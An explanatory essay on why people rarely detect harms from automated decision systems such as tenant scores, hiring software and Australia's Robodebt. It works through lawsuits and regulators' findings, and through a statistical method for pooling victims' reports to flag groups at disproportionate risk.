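# How harms from automated decisions are found when the people harmed cannot see them

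## Why people often cannot tell that a system has harmed them

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make, rank or steer decisions about people. Some apply a short list of rules that officials wrote, while others are machine-learning models, which derive rules from records of past cases. Governments use them to award benefits and choose whom to investigate for fraud. Companies use them to sort job applicants, set insurance prices, grant loans and vet tenants. Like the officials and managers whose work they take over, these systems make mistakes and can treat some groups worse than others. People who are harmed this way often never find out, because they do not know of the decision or cannot trace it to a system. Finding such an unseen harm usually takes evidence from beyond the person's own experience, such as other people's complaints, statistics, tests with invented applicants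 or leaked documents.

Mary Louis was told more than most people are about an automated decision against her. In the spring of 2021 Louis, a Black woman, applied for a flat in Malden, Massachusetts. She had a housing voucher, a federal subsidy that paid about 69% of her rent directly to the landlord. On 27 May the management company emailed her that a "third-party service" had turned her down because her SafeRent score was too low. SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score between 200 and 800, which it markets as a forecast of how well an applicant will keep to a lease. In July a member of staff told her, "we do not accept appeals". Louis sued, and her lawyers wrote in the *Amended Complaint* (2022) that SafeRent counted debts unrelated to renting, ignored the voucher, and told nobody how it weighted the factors in the score. Staff at another property admitted that they did not know why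 applicants failed either, "other than their score was not high enough". SafeRent settled in November 2024 for more than $2.2 million without admitting fault, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported, so no court decided whether the score discriminated.

To object, a person in Louis's position must know four things:

- that someone made a decision about them
- that a system shaped it
- that it was wrong, or unequal
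- who answers for it

Louis learned of the decision and the system from the email. She could not tell whether the score was wrong or unequal, because she saw neither the weights nor anyone else's result. It was also unclear who was responsible. The landlord pointed to the service, while SafeRent's position, according to Fortune (2024), was that it only supplied a report and left the decision to landlords. The judge let the claims against SafeRent go ahead.

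### Four gaps in knowledge

Most people have less information than an email naming the software would give them. Any of the four pieces of knowledge can be missing, and how the harm stays hidden depends on which one is.

A woman who would like to work as a mechanic but is never shown the advert has no refusal to contest, and as far as she knows nothing happened. The campaign group Global Witness ran experiments with job adverts on Facebook in six countries, and KVIA, a television station, reported that adverts for mechanics went mostly to men and adverts for preschool teachers mostly to women. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had indirectly discriminated by gender in how it displayed job adverts. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising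 model*, a women's rights foundation working with Global Witness had asked for the ruling. This makes sense, because no individual user could have known that she had a case. France's Defender of Rights reached a similar finding that October, and Meta objected, according to LexisNexis' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

A fraud check is easier to notice, but the person checked may think they were chosen by chance. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, a study for the Council of Europe, describes a French system that predicts fraud and error among people who receive family benefits, so that caseworkers can decide whom to check. A parent who gets a letter about a check does not see the system behind it, and may well suppose that everyone is checked sooner or later. Dutch students could suppose the same when the state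 used a risk profile to help check their grants. Because a check does not refuse anyone benefits, there may be no decision to appeal, even if the same kind of family is checked year after year. Equality bodies face a similar problem since, as Xenidis notes, they hardly know where to ask if administrations do not report using such systems.

Suppose an insurer quotes a driver €900 for a year's cover. She knows about the decision and can guess that software produced it, but she has nothing to compare the price with. To learn whether it is unfair, she would need the quote that the same insurer would give to someone like her in every respect but one, and insurers do not send out other people's quotes. In *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) gives the example of an online loan. A customer whom a bank turns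 down cannot see why, or whether the bank turns down a disproportionate share of women. He adds that the bank may not know either.

The last gap, over who is responsible for the harm, matters most when each person's loss is small. Imagine a benefits program that drops €2 a month from the payments of 40,000 households. Each household loses €24 a year, which is hardly worth an afternoon on the phone, but the total loss is €960,000 a year. Anyone who disputes the loss must first work out whether the fault lies with the agency, the contractor that wrote the software or the office that supplied the income data. Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* that some conduct of this kind does substantial collective harm without giving any one person a meaningful claim. He also treats where liability should fall in the supply chain as an open policy choice.

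### Error and unequal treatment

Two different things can be wrong with a decision, and they leave different traces.

Plain error means that the system had a fact wrong or misapplied a rule, for example by attaching a stranger's eviction to an applicant or counting the same income twice. One file is enough to show it, if somebody can open the file and check it against the facts. But The Markup, a news outlet that investigated tenant screening in the United States, found that an applicant who spots a mistake must dispute it with the screening company, which has 30 days to respond, and by then the landlord may have let the flat to someone else. The industry's trade group told the reporters that the errors they had found did not point to a systemic problem. The Markup could not check this, because the companies do not provide their error rates. So outsiders may not know how common mistakes are,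 even when each one is easy to prove.

Louis's score was a forecast, not an error in this sense, and one person's file is rarely enough to show whether a forecast was bad. Because the landlord turned her away, nobody will ever learn whether she would have paid the rent on that flat. She told a reporter, in an article that the AI Incident Database has copied, that she always pays her rent.

Unequal treatment shows only when many files are compared. If 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs through the same software, and 300 men and 180 women get interviews, the selection rate (the share of a group that receives a given result) is 30% for men and 18% for women. The impact ratio, which is the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.6. At the men's rate, 120 more women would have had interviews, but no single file shows which of the 820 rejected women they are. Each rejected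 woman can say only that there is roughly a one in seven chance that equal rates would have got her an interview, and her file looks just like those of the 700 rejected men.

A lawyer who opens one person's file and finds every fact correct has learned almost nothing about whether the system discriminates. An agency can also correct every error that people bring to it and still miss a pattern. *Dual erosion of equality and remedy in algorithmic decision systems* (Johari, 2026) discusses a system in the Indian state of Telangana that matched records on 30 million residents across government databases. The state cancelled 1.86 million food security cards between 2014 and 2019. Johari does not say how many of those cancellations were mistaken, but research on such matching in Indian welfare shows that false matches cluster among people with common names, inconsistent spellings and incomplete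 records, who are disproportionately the poorest and least educated. A family can prove that it was confused with another family in a different database, but finding out which groups are most affected requires a count of all the false matches.

### When a difference is unlawful

Discrimination law forbids or limits unequal treatment based on certain traits, called protected characteristics, so not every difference between groups breaks the law. NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), from a civil rights alliance, lists the seven in US federal housing law: race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, disability and familial status. The European Convention on Human Rights has an open-ended list that ends with "other status".

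Some systems select directly on such a trait, but more often they use a proxy, a seemingly neutral fact that correlates with the trait, as a postcode can with ethnic origin. A company might choose a proxy on purpose, but a machine-learning model can use one without anyone intending it, because it uses whatever correlations its data contain. Louis's lawyers argued that credit history acted as a proxy in the SafeRent score. In October 2021 the median credit score was 612 among Black consumers, 661 among Hispanic consumers and 725 among white consumers, so a tenant score that relies on credit history will tend to rank Black applicants lower without recording their race. These are national figures for ordinary credit scores, so showing the gap in SafeRent's scores requires the company's own records, which a court can order it to hand over in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the two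 sides exchange evidence.

American lawyers call it disparate impact when a neutral-looking practice falls harder on a protected group without sufficient justification, and European lawyers call it indirect discrimination. Neither requires intent. Most of the argument is over the justification. The European Court of Human Rights, as Zuiderveen Borgesius explains, asks whether the practice pursues a legitimate aim and whether the burden is reasonably proportionate to it. Louis's lawyers argued that a landlord has no good reason to care about old card debts when a public authority pays most of the rent, and that SafeRent could simply leave out debts unrelated to renting. A landlord might reply that Louis still owed the other 31% herself. An impact ratio of 0.6 can therefore support a discrimination claim, but it does not settle it.

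The disparate-impact doctrine is now in dispute in the United States. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer credit, finalised a rule that ends its use of disparate impact in lending cases (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission abandoned the doctrine in discrimination cases in August, arguing that such cases exceed its powers and in effect push companies to decide by race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). Mortgage lenders make much the same complaint in a suit against New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule (Romero, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, 2026). In October, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a lawsuit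 by two civic groups against the credit rule.

The availability of disparate impact claims matters a good deal for harms that nobody sees. These claims let a claimant argue from results instead of having to show that someone meant to discriminate, and any evidence of that intent is inside the company.

Harm can also go unnoticed because nobody has compared a system's results. An audit is a structured examination of a system's results or workings by its owner, a regulator or an outsider, and auditors often compare selection rates. An employer that has not checked its hiring system cannot warn the applicants the software screened out about possible discrimination. The Dutch equality body, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, published a survey of employers, *Onderzoek onder werkgevers naar werving- en selectie-algoritmes*, in which 12% used their own algorithms to select applicants. Employers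 hardly checked their systems for fairness, and few knew that such systems could discriminate.

### What automation changes

People's difficulty in seeing that a decision has harmed them mostly predates computers. A manager who rejects an application has never had to explain why to the applicant, and he may not know his own motives. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that used a program to select students in the 1980s. Its makers had trained it on earlier admissions, and it marked down women and people with immigrant backgrounds because the staff had done so for years. The program added no new bias. Some researchers even argue that algorithms are easier to test for bias than people are. A fair assessment compares automated decisions with the ones people actually make.

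Scale is the most obvious difference. In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, McKenna and Hartzog (2026) observe that lawmakers worry about new technologies largely because they reach so many people, yet usually rely on intuition when they deal with scale. Automated tenant screening is already widespread. In a survey of 400 California landlords for TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), almost two-thirds had received screening reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation.

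Widely used automated systems give the same answer in many places. An applicant refused by one prejudiced landlord can try another, but if several landlords buy the same tenant-screening score, she gets the same answer from each. The refusals look to her like independent judgements, so she may reasonably conclude that the trouble is with her.

Distance from the people responsible for a decision can also make harm harder to recognize. The property manager who showed Louis the flat saw no reason she would have trouble renting it. In the past, that manager might have made the decision, or at least argued with the person who did. In this case, the people Louis could talk to had no say, and she had never met anyone at the firm that set the score.

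In *Regulating AI Harms* (2026), circulated in 2024 as *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, the legal scholar Sylvia Lu gives a related account of why such harms escape notice, based on three features. The first is ubiquity, because the systems are now so common that people can hardly avoid them. The second is intangibility. The injury is often to privacy, autonomy or equality, with no immediate financial loss or physical hurt, so victims overlook it and courts struggle to recognise it. The third is aggregation, the build-up of harms that look negligible one at a time. For example, many apps tracking the same person together reveal a detailed picture of that person's life, even though each app reveals little.

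Lu's examples come largely from social media, data collection and facial recognition, and the account only partly fits decisions about homes, jobs and benefits. Louis's loss was tangible, since she did not get the flat and the one she eventually found cost $200 more a month, but she could not see whether the score had treated her as it treated others. Another difference is that small harms in Lu's cases build up on the same person, whereas a benefits error or a skewed hiring tool affects strangers who have no reason to compare their experiences.

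Lu also says that the incidents reported so far are only a small fraction of the total. That is plausible, but nobody can measure it because the rest are unreported. Johari acknowledges the same problem with his own cases, since he could study only systems that had left a paper trail, and equally bad ones may remain opaque.

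## Complaints, appeals and lawsuits by individuals

The law mostly deals with wrong decisions after somebody objects. A tribunal rules on a benefit when the claimant appeals, and a court takes up a rejection when the applicant sues. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called this arrangement a "fire alarm", a name still in use, in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a 1984 article about how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. Fire alarms are procedures that let citizens and interest groups challenge an agency's decision and ask for a remedy. In the alternative, a "police patrol", Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators were sensible to prefer alarms, because on patrol they spend much of their time on agencies that have done nothing wrong and miss whatever falls outside the sample,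 while people with a grievance come forward on their own and bear much of the cost.

Relying on complaints works well for a trade association that reads every rule its regulator issues, and less well for a person who cannot see what harmed her. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980–81), by William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat, describes three steps from injury to complaint. The injured person has to recognise that an experience was harmful (naming), hold someone else responsible for it (blaming) and ask them for a remedy (claiming). In one of the paper's examples, asbestosis became a ground for compensation only when shipyard workers who installed asbestos stopped taking it for granted that they would be short of breath after ten years in the trade. A job applicant who assumes that a better candidate won has not yet recognised a harm, and one who blames the recruiter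 for a score that came from a software company may complain to the wrong party.

### How 10,000 refusals become 12 complaints

Suppose an automated decision system wrongly refuses a benefit to 10,000 people. The shares below are invented to show how the losses multiply.

| Step | Share who take it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a wrong refusal | | 10,000 |
| Suspect an error | 30% | 3,000 |
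| Suspect that a system made it | 20% | 600 |
| Complain | 10% | 60 |
| File the complaint under the right heading | 20% | 12 |

The category a complaint is filed under matters because officials use it to look for patterns. Someone who files under "delay" or "staff conduct" may still get an answer, but an official who searches the records for software problems will not find the complaint.

Fixing one step has a limited effect. Even if all 600 people who suspected a system complained, only 120 complaints would be filed under the right heading. The table also leaves out the 2,400 people who suspect an error but never think of a system. If a tenth of them complained, that would be 240 complaints, four times the 60 above. The agency might correct all 240 files, but the mistakes would seem unrelated unless somebody combined the reports and looked for a pattern.

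Health insurance in the United States gives a real rate for a case where the first step is easier, because the insurer has openly refused to pay. In a January 2026 poll, a third of insured adults said an insurer had refused to cover a service or medicine their doctor prescribed in the past two years, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). KFF, a health policy research organisation, also analyses the data that federal law makes insurers report. In 2024 patients appealed fewer than 263,000 of about 85 million denied claims in marketplace plans, according to KFF figures quoted by the website Likelier. Insurers reversed 34% of the denials that patients appealed. So for every 10,000 denials, patients appealed about 31 and won 10 or 11.

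Appeal results don't show that a third of all denials are wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Many denials are also routine. In the figures KFF first published for 2023, 18% were for administrative reasons and only 6% were based on medical necessity. But so many denials go unappealed that even a low error rate would matter. If one in a hundred were wrong, that would be about 847,000 wrong denials a year, more than nine times the number reversed on appeal. *Prior authorizations are variable across ACA marketplace plans* (employercoverage, 2026) cites another KFF analysis, which found that in 2025 insurers reversed an average of 43% of the refusals to approve treatment in advance that patients contested. None of these figures separates denials by software from denials by staff.

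Discrimination goes unreported at similar rates. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights surveyed members of minorities across the EU and found that victims had not reported 88% of incidents of ethnic discrimination, according to nmd.bg's *The fight against discrimination and hate towards minorities still fails to deliver*. The survey is several years old and covers discrimination of every kind, mostly by people rather than automated systems. It could count only incidents that victims had recognised as discrimination, so it would have missed a person who didn't know that a scoring system had marked her down.

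People who recognise a harm may still not report it, and they have little reason to if they expect nothing from a complaint. In the same survey, victims had not reported 72% of incidents of hate-motivated violence. A later survey by the agency, covering Roma and Travellers in thirteen countries in 2024, found that discrimination against them was still invisible to institutions and that they had limited trust in those institutions (Agence Europe, *Incidents of discrimination towards Roma and Travellers remain invisible to institutions*).

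### One applicant with two birth dates

A single complaint can still expose a whole system. iTutorGroup, a company that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China, immediately rejected a woman's application in 2020. She applied again with the same details but a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. She complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. The EEOC sued in 2022, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that this had excluded more than 200 qualified applicants. The company denied wrongdoing but settled in 2023 for $365,000, as Kim and Eisler note in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*. Divided evenly among those applicants, that is less than $1,825 each.

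Her experiment changed one fact and kept everything else the same, as researchers do when they send out matched invented applications. It succeeded because the rule was absolute, the answer came at once and she could edit the age field. If the software had only marked older applicants down, rejecting 60% of them and 50% of younger ones, she would have learned little from one pair of applications. Assuming the two answers were independent, the older version would have failed and the younger one passed 30% of the time, and the opposite would have happened 20% of the time.

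Once the EEOC had her complaint, it could demand the company's records and count the other applicants, even if they had noticed nothing.

### More than a hundred rejections

Derek Mobley had weaker clues. He is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and his CV says he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to collect and sort applications, and every one turned him down. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour, according to his allegations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Another job, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that he said matched the contract work he was already doing there.

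Mobley complained in June 2021 to the EEOC, which had pursued iTutorGroup, but it dismissed his charge in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He sued Workday the following February. The court dismissed his first complaint for lack of detail but let him try again, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed but dismissed his claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. She found that the number and timing of the rejections, together with his allegation that Workday had trained its software on biased data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications.

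A claim can be plausible without strong evidence, and a long run of rejections is weaker evidence than it feels. Applicants sent more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications, according to testimony that the plaintiffs cite in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). If each application had that chance independently of the others, about 375 of every million people who sent 100 applications would match Mobley's record by luck alone. The rejections at night suggest that a machine sent them, but an employer's yes-or-no screening question could have triggered them just as well as a score.

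Judge Lin's ruling also addressed who is liable for the harm. Workday argued that it only sold software and was not an employer. Lin held that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it a task employers traditionally do, such as rejecting candidates. She considered a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who unknowingly used the tool would not have discriminated intentionally, and under Workday's position the vendor would not be liable either, so nobody would be.

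In May 2025, Judge Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let the plaintiffs notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join the age claim against Workday. Four people with hundreds of rejections between them had already come forward. Workday speculated that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination is no reason to keep people from hearing about it. More than 15,000 have joined. For many of them, the notice may have been the first sign that software could have had a part in their rejections. If so, the lawsuit helped them recognize a possible harm and identify who might be responsible.

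### What discovery has opened and what it has not

The plaintiffs have learned a fair amount through discovery about how the software works. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job posting and gives the employer a result of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Each employer can switch it on or off. Workday also handed over a list of its customers in October 2025.

The plaintiffs' lawyers were slow to use it. They had subpoenaed none of those customers by January 2026, two days before a deadline that depended on such evidence, and they seemed not to have downloaded some of Workday's documents for months. Lin wrote in the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that this raised serious questions about whether the lawyers could represent so many people.

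The evidence that would settle the matter has been harder to get. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its own bias tests. Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege covered the tests. The judge also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to demand the data from them, though some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. She did order Workday to produce demographic reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools for its own hiring. Maatman and his colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias tests to keep them privileged. Employers that follow this advice could lawfully withhold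 the best evidence of a disparity from the people it affects.

Mobley's lawyers asked the court on 14 September 2026 to certify a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments, which concern facts that rejected applicants cannot see. The company argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its software ever scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and lack of replies from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. By those numbers, fewer than one in five of the employers used the features, and applicants could not have told which. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery do not record it.

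These are one side's arguments, and Lin will hear them on 9 March 2027. She has already refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. As of December 2026, five and a half years after Mobley first complained, no court has decided whether the software treats older, Black or disabled applicants worse.

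### Appeals that people won while the scheme went on

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong at a later point than any in the table. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software compared the income they had reported each fortnight with annual totals from the tax office. Where the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips, it often spread the annual total evenly over the year. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half. Averaging would assign her A$500 in every fortnight. Even if she correctly reported no income while on benefits, the system would calculate that she had under-reported her income by A$500 a fortnight and demand money back.

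The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to the commission, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal were overturning debts calculated from average income by 2017, because an average does not show what a person earned in any particular fortnight. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and the department that ran the scheme did not appeal to the second level, where a ruling would have been public. The department went on raising debts against other people by the same method. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the method did not fit the legislation.

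Individual appeals put little pressure on an agency in this position. If it claims A$2,000 from each of 1,000 people, and ten of them appeal and win, it gives up A$20,000 and keeps its claim to A$1.98 million. At first, going to court did not change this. When Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case for a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, in 2019, the government wiped her debt, which left the court with little to decide. The lawyers then brought a case for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis and stopped relying on averaging alone. In 2021, the federal judge who approved a class action settlement put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

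The people who won at the tribunal had named the harm, blamed the right agency and claimed successfully, but each decision settled only one person's debt. No one with the power to stop the scheme had to act on what the decisions had in common. Requiring the agency to review similar cases after losing one would have helped more than an increase in appeals.

### The Apple Card complaints

Complaints can also draw attention to something that turns out to be lawful. In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his credit limit on the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Unlike strangers, spouses can see and compare each other's results.

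New York's Department of Financial Services examined the bank's data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in 2021. It found no unlawful discrimination against women. The department explained that spouses who share their money often assume a lender will treat them alike, but their credit histories can be quite different, for example when one holds the credit cards and the other is only an authorised user. It criticised the bank for poor customer service and for telling applicants too little about its decisions.

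The complainants were right about the gap but, on the regulator's evidence, wrong about its cause. A husband and wife differ in more than sex, and their two credit limits don't show which difference the lender acted on. The finding means that the bank had lawful reasons for the limits it set, but women may still have had thinner credit histories because of how couples used to arrange their finances. The complaints were useful because they led somebody with access to the data to check, though a regulator that relied only on the number of complaints would have reached the wrong conclusion.

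### Whether the visible cases stand for the rest

In *Incognito Consumer Harm* (2026), the legal scholar Yunsieg Kim describes wrongdoing that companies design so that most victims will not notice it, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that secretly films inside people's homes. The victims do not complain, no lawyer takes a case and no regulator receives a report, so discovery depends on leaks, hacks and whistleblowers. An essay by Kim and Jacob Eisler argues more generally that the legal system treats the injuries that become visible enough to litigate as if they were all the injuries that occur. They call this survivorship bias, the same error as judging how dangerous a mountain is by interviewing the climbers who came back.

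Kim's examples differ from most automated decisions because the vacuum cleaner's maker hides the act itself, whereas a landlord or employer usually tells people that it has refused them. The appeal and reporting rates above suggest that a similar filter operates anyway, and the harms that get through it are likely to be the ones that are easy to detect. iTutorGroup's rule was crude, and the applicant could expose it by editing one field. Software that lowered older applicants' scores slightly, through a proxy such as the year of a degree, would be harder to expose. A lawmaker who took iTutorGroup as typical would ban explicit age limits but not the use of such proxies.

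Robodebt is harder for Kim's account to explain, because the harm was detected and still continued. Hundreds of thousands of people received debt notices, the press covered them, and tribunal members explained what was wrong, yet the scheme ran for more than two years afterwards. Kim partly allows for this, since he also argues that the law often fails to recognise harms such as loss of control even after somebody has exposed them. But courts have always recognised a wrongful demand for money as an injury, and in this case the government avoided a binding ruling. The Apple Card complaints show a different problem, which is that the cases that come to light include mistaken suspicions as well as real harms.

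Kim and Eisler conclude that existing discrimination law would work if better information were available, and that software makes this information easier to collect because a tester can run the program again with one fact changed. They therefore want testers who submit invented applications, compulsory reports of results by group, and a right for regulators to demand those results. These are what McCubbins and Schwartz call "police patrols", meaning checks that look for violations without waiting for complaints.

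Mobley's case partly supports Kim and Eisler, who treat legal rules as a secondary obstacle. Lin had little difficulty applying statutes from the 1960s to a software company, and the plaintiffs have struggled mainly because they lack data. But some of that data exists, and attorney-client privilege keeps the plaintiffs from getting it. Such rules have been among the main obstacles in this lawsuit, so better detection would probably require some change in the law as well.

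Investigations that don't depend on complaints also need an agency willing to open them. Hilligoss, a Harvard law student, pointed out on the blog OnLabor that the EEOC can investigate without a complaint, and in 2006 an EEOC task force recommended using the agency's data on employers to find discrimination that victims cannot see. The EEOC supported Mobley against Workday's attempt to have his case dismissed. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order did not end private lawsuits, and Mobley's has continued without the agency.

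## Pooling reports from many people

One complaint about a refused loan is weak evidence against the lender, but a thousand can be much stronger, even if nobody has checked whether any are justified, because an analyst can compare the people who complained with all the lender's applicants. Suppose women over 65 make up 4% of a bank's loan applicants and 12% of those who complain. Either the bank refuses them more often than others, or they are more likely to complain when refused.

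Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, work out how much such a comparison can establish. They imagine a database for one system, such as a bank's loan software. People who believe the system has harmed them submit reports with a few facts about themselves, such as age and sex. After each report, a statistical test checks whether any group's share of the reports exceeds its share of the population served by more than a chosen factor. The test can be run without knowing what happened in any single case, but it requires the make-up of the whole population. A bank or benefits agency has that information, while an outsider may have to estimate it.

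### From a share of reports to a risk

Dai and colleagues use the report-to-incidence ratio to distinguish between a group that suffers more harm and one that complains more readily. The ratio is the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. If a system harms 5,000 people and the database receives 1,000 reports, the ratio is 0.2. Reports of harms that did not happen also count, so a group that often makes them has a higher ratio.

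A group may be over-represented among the reports because its members are harmed more often, because they report harm more readily, or both. Dividing its over-representation by its relative readiness to report (its reports per harm divided by the average) gives its relative risk (its rate of harm divided by the average rate). If a group's share of the reports is 1.75 times its share of the population, and its members report at most 1.25 times as readily as average, their risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

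Suppose a system harms 5,000 of 100,000 applicants, or 5%, and 1,000 reports come in, an average of 0.2 per harmed person. A typical group of 10,000 applicants would send 100 reports, but one group sends 175. If that group's reporting rate is at most 1.25 times the average, it sends at most 0.25 reports per harmed person, so 175 reports imply at least 700 harmed people. That is 7% of the group, 1.4 times the overall rate.

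The figure of 1.25 is an assumption. The database contains nothing about people who did not report, so whoever runs it has to justify the figure with outside evidence.

### Checking after every report

An ordinary significance test assumes that the data are checked once. Someone who repeats the test after every report and stops at the first suspicious result will raise many false alarms, just as a fair coin will look biased at some point if you toss it for long enough. Waiting for a fixed number of reports before testing would avoid this, but any harm would continue in the meantime.

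One of the tests in the paper solves this problem with an idea from gambling. An imaginary gambler starts with €1 and bets, before each report, that it will come from a particular group. The odds are fair if the group's share of the reports is exactly at the permitted limit. If the true share is at or below the limit, she cannot expect to gain, and the chance that her money ever reaches €10 is at most one in ten, however long she plays. An administrator who accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm can therefore check the gambler's total after every report and raise the alarm when it reaches €10.

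With 115 groups there are 115 gamblers, and one of them may get lucky. The usual correction divides the 10% risk of a false alarm among them, so each gambler must reach €1,150 before the alarm sounds. Because winnings compound, a gambler whose winnings grow at a steady rate needs about three times as many reports to reach €1,150 as to reach €10. On real vaccine data, Dai and colleagues found that the correction delayed the alarm only slightly.

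### Results on vaccines and mortgages

The vaccine data came from the US government's database of suspected side effects. Later studies established that Covid-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men. Dai and colleagues replayed the myocarditis reports in the order they arrived, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. With the limit on a group's share of reports set at twice its share of vaccinated people, the gambling test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Raising the limit to three times delayed the first alarm only until 5 April.

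The test was easier because the researchers knew to look for myocarditis and the law requires health professionals and manufacturers to report some side effects, so a patient did not have to make the connection alone.

Refused borrowers get no such help, and the mortgage experiment used simulated reports. Dai and colleagues generated them from 2019 applications to three of the largest US lenders, using data in which The Markup had found racial disparities. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They defined 115 groups by race, sex and age, and tried three patterns of reporting. The table gives the average number of reports before the gambling test's first alarm and, in brackets, the flagged group's true risk relative to the average.

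| Limit on over-representation | Applicants with the healthiest finances report most | Everyone refused reports | Applicants with the weakest finances report most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The flagged groups faced a much higher risk even when most of the reports came from people whose finances might have justified a refusal. A faster test in the same paper, which relies on an approximation, was more prone to false alarms. With a limit of 1.6 and the financially weakest applicants reporting most, it flagged groups after an average of 271 reports, although their true risk averaged only 1.05. Even a correct alarm doesn't prove discrimination, because lenders consider more than debt and income, but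 it is a good reason to ask the lender for its records.

The groups don't have to be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest testing whether reports cluster around one batch of a medicine. A benefits agency could test whether they cluster among people with two employers, or people whose records came from a particular office. That would help find plain errors as well as unequal treatment.

### When the harmed group reports least

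The simulated borrowers reported far more often than real people do, since even the most reluctant category reported one refusal in ten. If refused borrowers reported as rarely as American patients appeal denied insurance claims, about 31 times in 10,000, it would take roughly 350,000 refusals to collect the 1,073 reports in the middle column. The method still works when everyone under-reports equally, because each group's share of the reports stays the same, but it takes longer. A national benefits agency might collect enough reports within a year or two, but a medium-sized employer never would. Harm to a small group also takes longer to detect than harm to a large group that is equally affected.

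Underreporting does more damage when some groups report less readily than others. If a group faces twice the average risk but its members report half as readily, it sends exactly the share of reports expected for its size, and the test finds nothing. The assumption about reporting only limits how much a group over-reports, which protects the lender from a false accusation, but nothing in the method protects a group that reports too little. An administrator therefore can't treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that a system is fair, especially when the harm is hard to see, because the people worst affected may also be the least aware of it.

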